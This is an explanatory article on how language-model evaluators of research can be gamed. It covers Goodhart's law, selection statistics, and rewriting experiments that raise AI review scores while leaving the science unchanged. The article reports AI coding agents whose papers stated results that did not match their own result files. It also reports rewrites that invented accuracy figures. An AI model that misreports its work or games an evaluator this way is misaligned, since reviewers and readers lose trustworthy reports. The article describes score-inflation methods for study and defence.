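# Gaming of language-model judgements of research quality, and calibration against human experts

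## How language models are used to judge research

Language models can read a whole scientific paper and produce a review with a rating, a grade, or a table of the paper's findings. Conferences, AI developers and researchers use them because papers now arrive faster than qualified people can read them. Here, a "language-model evaluator" means any language model used to score, grade, rank or extract information from research. How far people can rely on an evaluator depends on whether its scores agree with those of experts, and whether they still agree once authors, or AI systems that write papers, start writing to raise their scores.

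Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, a second model scores them, and the developers report the five highest-scoring papers as the system's best work. Most of this has already happened. In February 2026 the company Analemma started FARS, a group of cooperating AI agents that picks a research question in machine learning, plans and runs the experiments, and writes up the result without human help. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that FARS produced 100 papers in its first 228 hours. The papers came out with reviews from PaperReview.ai, an automatic service, and *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) analyses the scores of the first 103.

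*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes all 166 papers that Analemma's system eventually wrote, including weak ones and negative results, and volunteers recruited by the team reviewed 140 of them. Other developers select which papers to report. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives an average rating of 5.75 for three papers that its authors chose from a larger generated set, against 4.50 or less for papers from five other systems. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know how large the set was and how the papers were chosen. If they were chosen by a model's score, they may be the best research in the set, or they may just have wording that the model scores highly.

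### Three forms of evaluator

An AI reviewer does the job of a conference reviewer. The software that Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* takes a paper as a PDF and returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating. The material given to the model varies a good deal. For *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) converted 984 submissions to text, keeping the tables but only the captions of figures, and passed them to six models. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which receives only the manuscript, with AI agents that could also open the code, logs and result files behind each paper.

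A rubric grader answers a fixed list of questions about a piece of research, and a formula combines the answers into a grade. The questions might include whether the authors compared their method with a published baseline and whether they repeated each experiment, and the grade could be the weighted share of "yes" answers. PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, uses rubrics that split each replication into a hierarchy of smaller requirements. Some tools fall between a rubric grader and an AI reviewer. The United Nations University offers one that scores and ranks a batch of papers against criteria the user sets and reviews each paper with supporting quotations, while people decide which papers to accept or reject.

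An extractor pulls claims, numbers or outcomes out of a paper for use in a later score. From a results table it might return an accuracy of 81.4%, a baseline of 79.9% and three repetitions, without judging the work's quality. Someone can then compare those values with another source. Zhang and colleagues, for example, checked whether the numbers in AI-written papers matched the stored result files, and whether the citations led to real publications. Statements without a definite value are harder to check this way. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, reports that the system's claim-checking component does not fully catch exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which contain no number to test.

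Most researchers will encounter a model evaluator through conferences, whose rules differ widely. Baumann and colleagues compare the policies of several leading AI conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed reviewers to write their 2026 reviews with a language model, while NeurIPS prohibited this for the core reviewing tasks in 2025. ICML 2026 let authors choose whether their reviewers could use a model to understand papers and polish reviews, or could not use one at all. AAAI 2026 itself supplied model-written reviews alongside the human ones. NeurIPS 2024 tested a rubric grader, an assistant that worked through a submission checklist.

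National research assessment, in which a public body grades the research of a country's universities, is also short of expert reading time. An AI reviewer or a rubric grader could grade each paper, or give a second opinion on a panel's grade.

Developers of AI research agents use evaluators to measure how well their systems perform. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares versions of the AI Scientist, another system that writes complete papers, using the team's own Automated Reviewer. The benchmark in Ravideshik and Kejriwal's *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) used three language models as the only judges of 75 papers from five systems, at 15 to 30 minutes a paper. In FARS, a proposal normally has to pass an automated quality check before the experiments begin, but after repeated failures the system proceeds with the best draft it has.

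An evaluator can also supply the reward in training. CycleResearcher pairs an agent that writes papers with an agent that reviews them. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward, so the score shapes what the writing agent learns to produce. A milder approach uses the score to revise a paper without retraining the model. Kong and colleagues describe a system, ARIS, that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through rounds of review and revision. It also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims that night, so some of the rise may reflect better research.

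### What makes up research quality

A single rating combines several judgements that need different evidence. Venues name these judgements differently (ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing platform for computational linguistics, asks about "excitement" as well as soundness), but four components cover most of them.

| Component | The question | What the text alone can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Can a competent reader follow what the authors did and found? | Nearly all of it |
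| Soundness | Do the methods and evidence support the claims? | Visible flaws in design and reasoning, but not whether the experiments ran as described |
| Originality | Has anyone done this before? | Only what the authors say about earlier work; the rest takes a search of the literature |
| Significance | Will the result change what other people do or believe? | Little, since the answer depends on the state of the field and on later work |

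The same paper can get very different scores for different components. *ScientistOne* ran papers from several AI systems through an automatic reviewer, and the systems' average scores were between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity and between 1.1 and 2.3 for soundness.

The gap in the soundness row matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues had three commercial coding agents write 117 papers and compared the reported results with the files the agents had left behind. The results did not match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. Even an expert could not have established this from the manuscript alone. Average ratings were also lower when the reviewing agents could open the files, by 0.42 points for Codex and 0.85 for Claude Code. This is weaker evidence, because the agents that saw the files were different reviewers with different instructions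 and may have been stricter.

Clarity is the component an evaluator can judge best from the text, and also the one a writer can most easily change without more research. Length, tone and framing are surface features, which can change while the methods, evidence and results stay the same.

### Proxy, target and Goodhart's law

The score is a proxy, measured in place of the target, which is research quality. A proxy can work well without measuring its target directly. If careful researchers tend to write good prose, a score that depends mainly on prose will still rank their papers sensibly. It will stop doing so once everyone can produce good prose, whether or not their research is careful.

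The economist Charles Goodhart met this problem in monetary policy while at the Bank of England. Around 1970, he found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held and their incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation meant that it could control the growth of money through interest rates alone. The Bank lifted them in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart thought the reform itself was much of the cause, because it encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying higher interest. He also noticed that, in most developed countries, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide.

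A half-joking remark from 1975 stated as a law that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The best-known wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the national auditing of teaching and research at British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Here "target" means a figure that people try to reach, whereas in "proxy and target" it means the quality the figure is meant to measure.) Later writers have divided the law into variants according to how the link between measure and goal breaks.

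Hatzel and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to peer review. They argue that once authors optimise their papers for a model's reviews, the reviews may stop reflecting quality, even if they did at first. Gaming means raising a proxy, such as the model's score, without a matching rise in the target, such as the paper's quality. It does not require bad intent. If an author asks a chatbot to make a paper more convincing and the same experiments then get a higher score, the author has gamed the evaluator without meaning to.

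### Reading the statistics

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 (in perfect step) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly opposed). Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. If experts give three papers 4, 6 and 8, and a model gives them 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, even though the model's scores are all two points too high.

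Mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's scores and the experts' in either direction, captures that generosity. In this example it is 2. A small error can still mislead when most papers get similar scores. On ACL Rolling Review's scale of 1 to 5, Hatzel and colleagues found that giving every paper a 2.5 produced an error of 0.68. The language model GPT-5.4 assessed each paper, but its error averaged 0.76 across their prompts.

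In Ravideshik and Kejriwal's benchmark, scores from Gemini and Claude had a rank correlation of 0.91 with each other, while GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.32 with either. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the high figure as validation of automatic review, but the study contains no expert scores, so the figure shows only that two models put the papers in nearly the same order. Both models could be giving higher scores to papers with the same surface features.

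The remaining measures are easiest to explain with a single set of papers. ICLR reviewers rate papers on a scale that runs up to 10, and Zhang and colleagues use 6 as a rule-of-thumb threshold for acceptance, though real decisions also depend on the reviewers' arguments and the competing papers. They gave the Stanford Agentic Reviewer 100 papers that ICLR 2025 had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. The tool returns a score but no verdict, so they read each review and labelled it as an acceptance or a rejection. They counted 76 acceptances among the accepted papers and 52 among the rejected ones.

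Sensitivity is the share of good papers that an evaluator accepts, and specificity is the share of bad papers that it rejects. If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, the sensitivity here is 76% and the specificity is 48%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of categorical judgements agree beyond what chance would produce. The tool and the conference agreed on 124 of the 200 papers, or 62%. A tool that accepted the same number of papers at random would have agreed on about 50%. Kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible, (62 − 50) / (100 − 50), which gives 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

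The tool gave accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34. Dividing this gap of 0.25 by the typical spread of scores within the groups, about 0.67, gives a Cohen's d of roughly 0.37. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The human reviewers' averages for the same papers were 1.52 points apart, but this comparison favours the reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

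The threshold of 6 does not transfer well from human reviewers to this tool, which scores even the average accepted paper below 6. Of the 102 FARS papers that Zhang and colleagues scored, only one reached 6, but their reading of the written reviews suggests that the tool would have accepted 22%. A developer who reported the top five could present them as one success and four near misses, or as the best of about twenty acceptable papers.

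## Why a score loses its meaning once it is selected on

A developer who reports the five best-scoring papers out of 100 is using the score to select, and so is a conference that rejects every paper below a cut-off. A high score may be decent evidence of good research among all 100 papers. But papers that the evaluator overrates are more likely to be selected, so a high score among the five selected papers is also a sign that the evaluator made an error in the paper's favour.

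*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people select on it or try to raise it. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates the four with height and basketball. Tall people tend to be better players, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter (regressional). The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Practising basketball does not make anyone taller (causal). Players who know that a team picks by height may lie about theirs (adversarial).

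### The four variants in research scoring

In the regressional variant, the score is quality plus random error, so selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for error. If an AI reviewer's rating of the same paper varies by a point from run to run, the top-rated paper in a batch probably got its rating from a lucky run as well as good research. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has errors.

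The extremal variant concerns papers unlike any that people used to check the evaluator. A team might compare a rubric grader with experts on 200 ordinary conference papers and find that papers with more baseline comparisons are better. A search through thousands of AI-written drafts could then turn up a paper with 60 baselines, none of them relevant. The relation between baselines and quality may never have been linear, and the 200 papers may have been too similar to show this. Or something may change at the extreme, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

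The causal variant arises when someone changes the score, or something that feeds into it, instead of choosing among existing papers. For example, careful researchers may tend to write frank limitations sections, and an evaluator may give higher scores to papers that have one. If a developer then instructs a paper-writing agent to add such a section to every paper, the scores rise but the research is no more careful. *Goodhart Taxonomy* tests for this variant by checking whether the problem goes away when people only select high-scoring papers and do nothing to raise the scores.

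In the adversarial variant, another party with its own goal responds to the measure. Once a conference uses an AI reviewer, authors who want their papers accepted can rewrite them to suit it. They can also run a copy of the reviewer on 20 papers and, without changing the text, submit only the one that scores highest. The conference then doesn't know about the other 19. Manheim and Garrabrant link this variant to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use an indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also link it to the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

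*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's post, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because the relation that Goodhart studied broke down, whereas random error leaves the relation between score and quality intact and only makes the winner look better than it is. This matters in practice because a known random error is fairly easy to correct for.

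### The best of 20 papers

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Put the scores and the true quality of a set of papers on standardised scales, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Assume that score and quality are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve, and that the average quality of papers with a given score rises in a straight line as the score rises. With a correlation of 0.3, the line is:

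expected quality = 0.3 × score

If we select the highest-scoring of 20 papers, and scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the selected paper will usually be much less exceptional than its score suggests. The highest of 20 independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.87, so the paper's expected quality is 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. A score of 1.87 is higher than about 97% of papers' scores, but a quality of 0.56 is better than only about 71% of papers. A perfect evaluator would select a paper with a quality of 1.87 on average, so this evaluator achieves 30% of the possible gain. Individual winners vary widely, and about 28% of them are worse than the average paper.

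If the correlation is 0.15, the winner's score is still 1.87, so a reader can't detect the weaker correlation from the score. The expected quality falls to 0.28, and the chance that the winner is worse than the average paper rises to about 39%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of papers.

| Papers scored | Winner's expected score | Expected quality (correlation 0.3) | Expected quality (correlation 0.15) |
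|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The gap between score and quality widens as a developer selects from more papers. Scoring more papers is also a poor substitute for a better evaluator. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.15, the developer would need to score roughly 6,000 papers for the top-scoring one to match the expected quality of the top scorer among 20 papers at a correlation of 0.3.

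The top-scoring paper is still the right one to pick here, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out. Its quality is lower than its score suggests, but its expected quality is the highest in the batch. The mistake is to report its score of 1.87 as its quality. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Here that means multiplying the score by 0.3. People who do not know the correlation can use one evaluator to choose the paper and another to estimate its quality, as long as the two make independent errors. Two language models are unlikely to meet that condition, because they learned from much the same text.

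### Rare large errors

The calculation assumes that the 20 papers are independent, that the correlation comes from papers like these, and that nobody has edited a paper to raise its score. It also treats scores as continuous. Real ratings often come in whole points, so several papers can tie for the top score, and choosing among them at random loses some of the gain.

The bell curve is a strong assumption too, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount (the tail of the gap between them). Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when such large errors are more common. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not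 advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

Suppose that, in the same example, 1 paper in 100 happens to contain wording that adds 5 to its score, whatever its quality, and that the correlation among the rest is still 0.3. The expected quality of the best-scored paper then falls from 0.56 to 0.46 in a batch of 20, and from 0.75 to 0.33 in a batch of 100. The larger batch now gives a worse paper on average, because it has a 63% chance of including at least one paper with the wording, and such a paper will almost certainly score highest. A team that checked the evaluator against experts on 50 papers would have about a 60% chance of seeing no such paper.

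### Drafts of a single paper

Developers usually estimate an evaluator's correlation with experts across different papers, but authors and AI systems often use its score to choose among drafts of one paper.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model score several chatbot answers to each of 5,000 user prompts and compared the scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the model's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. The two sets of ratings largely agreed on which prompts had good answers overall, but that agreement doesn't help someone choose among answers to one prompt.

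The drop may not be the same size for papers as for chatbot answers, but the reason for it still applies. Papers differ in their questions, data, methods and results, and even a crude evaluator may pick up some of these differences. Twenty drafts of one paper can share all of these and differ mainly in wording, so the correlation between score and quality may be lower among them, and their quality also varies less. If the correlation among drafts is 0.15, and their quality varies a fifth as much as quality varies between papers, the winning draft is better than the average draft by 1.87 × 0.15 × 0.2, or about 0.06 of the standard deviation between papers. Its score could still be far above the other drafts' scores. The correlation could instead be higher among drafts than across papers, since the evaluator no longer has to compare different topics, but a check across papers cannot establish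 this.

### Ten hours before the deadline

So far, nobody has changed the papers. Now suppose an author has ten hours left to work on a paper. An hour of experiments adds 0.1 to both its score and its quality. An hour of rewriting adds 0.3 to its score and nothing to its quality.

Ten hours of experiments would raise both the paper's quality and its score by 1.0. Ten hours of rewriting would raise the score by 3.0 and leave the quality unchanged. An author who cares only about the score will spend all ten hours rewriting, because each hour moved from rewriting to experiments lowers the score by 0.2. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because rewriting raises the score without improving quality, and also the adversarial variant, because the author's goal differs from that of the people who rely on the score.

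But rewriting probably does not keep raising the score at the same rate. Suppose the first hour adds 0.3 and each further hour adds half as much as the one before. The second hour then adds 0.15 and the third only 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 from an hour of experiments. An author who wants the highest score therefore rewrites for two hours and runs experiments for eight. The score rises by 1.25 and the quality by 0.8. That is 0.2 less quality than ten hours of experiments would add, whereas the loss was 1.0 when rewriting added the same amount every hour.

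If a language model can do each of those hours of rewriting in six minutes, the author will do five rounds in half an hour and spend the other nine and a half hours on experiments. Rewriting then adds 0.58 to the score instead of 0.45, but the quality rises by 0.95. Fast automatic rewriting can therefore inflate scores more while taking less time away from research.

This result depends on rewriting losing its effect on the score while experiments keep theirs. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model an agent who divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. Returns in their model diminish on the measured feature as a whole, so each further point is harder to earn whichever activity earns it. If 20 minutes of rewriting can replace an hour of experiments without lowering the score, the agent can spend the other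 40 minutes on more rewriting and score higher. Their proof shows that an agent in this position puts no effort into the replaceable activity, whatever the budget and however the returns diminish.

A second measure can restore the incentive if it is hard enough to fake. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a student can cheat on a test, copy the homework from the internet, or study, which helps with both. Even if an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 units to the relevant mark and an hour of studying adds only 2 to each, a teacher can weight the two marks so that studying is the best use of every hour. The same could work for papers. Suppose a conference also scores each paper's code and logs, an hour of experiments also adds 0.1 to this second score, and an hour spent dressing up the files adds 0.12. If the second score counts three times as much as the first, an hour of experiments is worth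 0.4 in total, against 0.36 for dressing up the files and 0.3 for rewriting. But if dressing up the files added 0.3 an hour, no choice of weights would make experiments the best option.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who finds attention equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, so that higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, as opponents of incentives based on school test results have argued. This suggests that a research funder may sometimes do better to attach no reward to a score.

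Acceptance thresholds affect who games a score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people choosing between improvement, which is certain to work, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. Those close to the threshold manipulate in every type of equilibrium, because they need only a little luck to pass. Others improve if the effort required is low enough, but if it is high enough, everyone who acts manipulates. A stricter threshold changes which people manipulate, while the relative effort and effectiveness of the two options determine the overall pattern. By this reasoning, borderline papers are a good place to look for gaming.

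### When every author rewrites

If all authors gain the same amount from rewriting, the ranking of their papers does not change. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models this as a rat race in which authors put effort into polish that leaves the underlying quality of their papers unchanged, and each further improvement in polish takes more effort than the last. Each author has a reason to polish, but the journal accepts the same share of papers regardless, so their combined effort is wasted.

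The ranking becomes less accurate when some authors raise their scores more than others, perhaps because they have more money or better tools. If these gains are unrelated to quality and have the same standard deviation as the original scores, a correlation of 0.3 between score and quality falls to 0.21. If their standard deviation is 1.7 times as large, the correlation falls to 0.15, the lower value in the best-of-20 example.

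Hakobyan predicts that the rat race will weaken as reviewers turn to AI. The prediction assumes that when a reviewer lets AI do the work, the report is pure noise and polish has no effect on it. That may be true of a reviewer who submits generic text, but not of an AI reviewer that reads the paper and whose rating depends on the wording. In that case, the return to polish could rise.

### Edits that experts would not reward

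The effort example simply declared that rewriting adds nothing to quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, give a formal definition that says what this means in terms of expert judgement. Let *x* be the original paper and *x′* an edited version. *V* is the score that a consensus of responsible expert reviewers would give, and *f* is the AI reviewer's score. An edit is admissible if

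|*V*(*x′*) − *V*(*x*)| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a tolerance that allows for the noise in human reviewing. The edited text must also be about as predictable to a language model as normal scientific prose, so that it does not look odd. Among the edits that meet both conditions, the author looks for the one with the highest *f*. The AI reviewer is vulnerable if some admissible edit makes *f*(*x′*) much larger than *f*(*x*).

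Under the definition, an edit can change the meaning of a passage and still count as gaming, as long as experts would rate the paper about the same. The definition excludes edits that would raise experts' rating by more than the tolerance, so making a confusing paper much clearer is not gaming. But *V* is an assumption. Li and colleagues rewrote abstracts and found that AI reviewers' ratings often rose, but they report no expert ratings of the edited papers. They rely on having changed only the abstract, and for one of their three rewriting strategies they also had a language model check that the meaning was the same.

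Experts' judgements of a paper depend partly on how it is written. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had two professional editors spend about six hours in total on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students. The students checked that the edited versions kept their meaning. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five different edited ones, without knowing about the editing. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. With a tolerance of one point on that scale, expert judgement would count as unchanged by the editing, despite the effect on acceptance.

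The economists spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, so the result applies best to quick screening. Other evidence is more limited. Feld and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Armstrong in which better writing led experts to rate papers lower, but the experiment altered only the conclusions of four management papers. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020), scholars tended to rate the scientific quality of abstracts lower when they were written in non-standard English, even though the scientific content was the same. However, only 37 people rated all four abstracts, a survey error spoiled part of the design, and the effect was not statistically significant in several analyses.

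Li and colleagues' premise may hold for many small edits to an abstract, but it needs checking each time. If rewriting adds 0.3 standard deviations to a model's score and 0.2 to the experts' ratings of the same papers, it inflates the model's score by only 0.1, taking the experts' ratings as the standard. But the economists may have responded partly to real clarity, which is part of quality, and partly to a surface feature that also influenced the model.

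### The size of the effect

The theory shows how a score can fail, but not how badly real scores do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to reviewers, who can check papers carefully or rely on signs of merit that are easy to check. Researchers in the model choose between exploratory research and work aimed at acceptance. Once the share of superficial reviews passes a threshold, work aimed at acceptance becomes more rewarding. If more of that work adds to reviewers' load, superficial reviewing also becomes more attractive. Under some conditions, the same rules can lead a community to settle into either careful reviewing of exploratory research or superficial reviewing of papers written to be accepted, depending on where it starts. Liu and colleagues describe their numerical inputs as illustrative, and the model's time steps do not correspond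 to months or years.

The figures in the ten-hour example are just as arbitrary. If an hour of rewriting added 0.03 to the score instead of 0.3, the same score-seeking author would spend all ten hours on experiments. Researchers can only find out which figure is more accurate by rewriting real papers and measuring how much their scores change.

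## Experiments that change the writing and hold the science fixed

In a rewriting experiment, an AI reviewer rates a paper. An editor, usually a second language model, then rewrites parts of it without changing the methods, data or results, and the AI reviewer rates the new version. If the rating rises, the new wording is the likely cause.

But ratings also change when nobody edits the papers. Hatzel and colleagues had the language model Qwen3.6-35B review the same 984 unedited papers repeatedly, and compared each paper's first score with its last. The score rose for 27% of the papers and fell for 28%. Useless edits could therefore appear to have raised the scores of 27% of papers. A sound experiment compares the scores of edited papers with repeat scores of unedited ones, or collects enough reviews of each version to average out the variation. If the editor tries many versions and keeps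 the one with the highest score, that version also needs fresh reviews, because its score is partly luck.

The editor also needs strict rules, or the science will change along with the wording. *Style over Substance?* (2026) instructs its rewriting model to keep every statement, number, technical term and citation, to add nothing, and to keep the length about the same. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) divides each paper into three zones. The editor may not change data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. It may reword the methods and the analysis of results if the facts stay the same. It may rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion freely, as long as it makes no claim that the original paper doesn't support. The last rule is the hardest to enforce, because the editor can easily make a conclusion slightly stronger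 without changing the evidence.

### A single automatic rewrite

Baumann and colleagues tested "paper laundering", their term for a cosmetic rewrite that raises a paper's AI review score without improving the science. To keep the author's effort minimal, they gave a language model the source file of each of 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions, along with an AI review of it, and asked for an improved version in a single pass. They tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

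The GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text by itself or similar models above equally good text by others. But GPT models did all the rewriting, so it could also be that the GPT reviewers are easier to sway, whoever writes the text.

The rewrites also probably changed more than the style. The prompts told the model to address every weakness in the review and to add missing comparisons, and one prompt also asked for phrasing that would steer an automated reviewer. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer statements of the contributions. But one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another a theorem with no proof. Such additions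 change what the paper reports without improving the research, so some of the 0.45 may have come from made-up evidence.

Two other teams got smaller effects from similar rewrites. Yang and colleagues reproduced the single rewrite on a subset of their own papers and measured a gain of 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hatzel and colleagues adapted Baumann's prompt, removing instructions that could cause more than cosmetic changes, and applied it for ten rounds. Scores rose for 31% of papers and fell for 25%, much like the results for unedited papers. The effect was tiny (a Cohen's d of 0.07) and missed the strict significance threshold they had set, although it would have passed the usual 5% threshold.

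### Rewriting the abstract alone

An editor that can change only the abstract has little room to invent experiments. Li and colleagues tested abstract-only editing on 100 papers: 40 rejected by ICLR 2025, 40 rejected by Agents4Science (a 2025 conference for papers written by AI systems), and 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*. In the conference papers, the abstract made up about 3.5% of the text.

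The team searched for higher-scoring abstracts over five rounds. In each round, a language model usually wrote four new abstracts, and the one with the best average rating over six AI reviews replaced the current version if it scored higher. The team tried three strategies: rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and overstating the paper's contributions. They then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the edited one. An edit counted as a success only if the average rating rose and the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level.

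About 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers had a score that rose, by the experiment's own criterion, under at least one of the three strategies (the attack success rate). Three tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false success for at most 15% of papers, so chance can't explain this result. More than 60% of papers got some increase, significant or not, from at least one strategy, but this is much weaker evidence. If an unedited paper got three more sets of reviews, at least one set would have a higher average than the original in up to three cases out of four.

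Among the papers for which the rewriting succeeded, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the other papers' ratings stayed the same on average, the gain across all 80 papers was about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini, which is close to Baumann's result.

The AI reviewers also scored soundness, contribution and presentation separately. In the successful cases, the soundness and contribution scores rose more than the presentation score. A new abstract can't make an experiment more sound, so this is some of the best evidence that the reviewers were responding to how the work was described.

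The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had first rated below 4, and below 30% for those rated between 4 and 7. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because papers that got unluckily low ratings the first time would tend to get higher ratings the second time even without editing. Averaging eight reviews reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The method worked less well on the journal papers. With the strongest strategy, writing a new abstract from a summary, it succeeded for 4 of the 20 papers when Gemini was the reviewer and for 1 when GPT-5.4 Mini was. One success in 20 is what a 5% test would produce by chance. The journal papers had already been through peer review. They were also about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read.

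An author doesn't need to know which model will review the paper. Li and colleagues tested abstracts they had optimised for one reviewer on larger models from the same company, on models from the other company and with different review prompts. The edits generally succeeded less often, but when they succeeded, the gains were about as large as before. Optimising an abstract took around five minutes and cost about $1.

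### Repeated edits across the whole paper

The largest gains come from Yang and colleagues, whose method, "adversarial repackaging", combines a search with edits to the whole paper. An AI agent reads a paper's reviews, edits the presentation within the three zones and gets three new reviews. It keeps the new version only if the reviews have improved enough, and repeats the process for up to eight rounds. The team ran it on more than 500 unpublished papers posted online up to April 2026, so the reviewing models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They left out papers with very high or very low scores.

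| Reviewing model | Average rating before | Average rating after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain across the three models was 1.21 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a point. This is a large effect, since the same three models rated accepted papers only about 1 point higher, on average, than rejected ones when they reviewed 64 past ICLR submissions.

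Luck explains little of the gain. Keeping the best of up to eight versions favours those that happened to get high scores, but the standard deviation between reviews of the same version was only 0.10 to 0.28 points, depending on the model. With three reviews per version, such luck would add at most about a quarter of a point. The edited papers also scored higher when reviewed by models that had played no part in the search. The average gain was then 0.88, ranging from 0.13 to 1.93 depending on which model guided the edits and which reviewed the result.

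Rounds were more likely to succeed when the agent changed how a paper described its contribution or its relation to earlier work than when it polished sentences or tidied tables. For example, the agent kept 49% of the versions from rounds where it reworked the discussion of earlier research, but 28% from rounds that included local polishing. Most rounds combined several edits, and the agent chose them in response to the reviews, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of any one kind of edit.

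Yang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three reviewers, compare the reviews before and after each round. Praise became stronger in 86% of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68% and harsher in the other 32%. In 16% of the rounds that raised the overall rating, the criticism became harsher, which a reader who saw only the rating would miss. In a separate check on pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, Claude identified the direction of the difference at least 85% of the time.

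Reframing raised the ratings of papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on only one dataset, but the ratings levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just short of the acceptance threshold. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. The AI reviewers were still partly sensitive to missing evidence.

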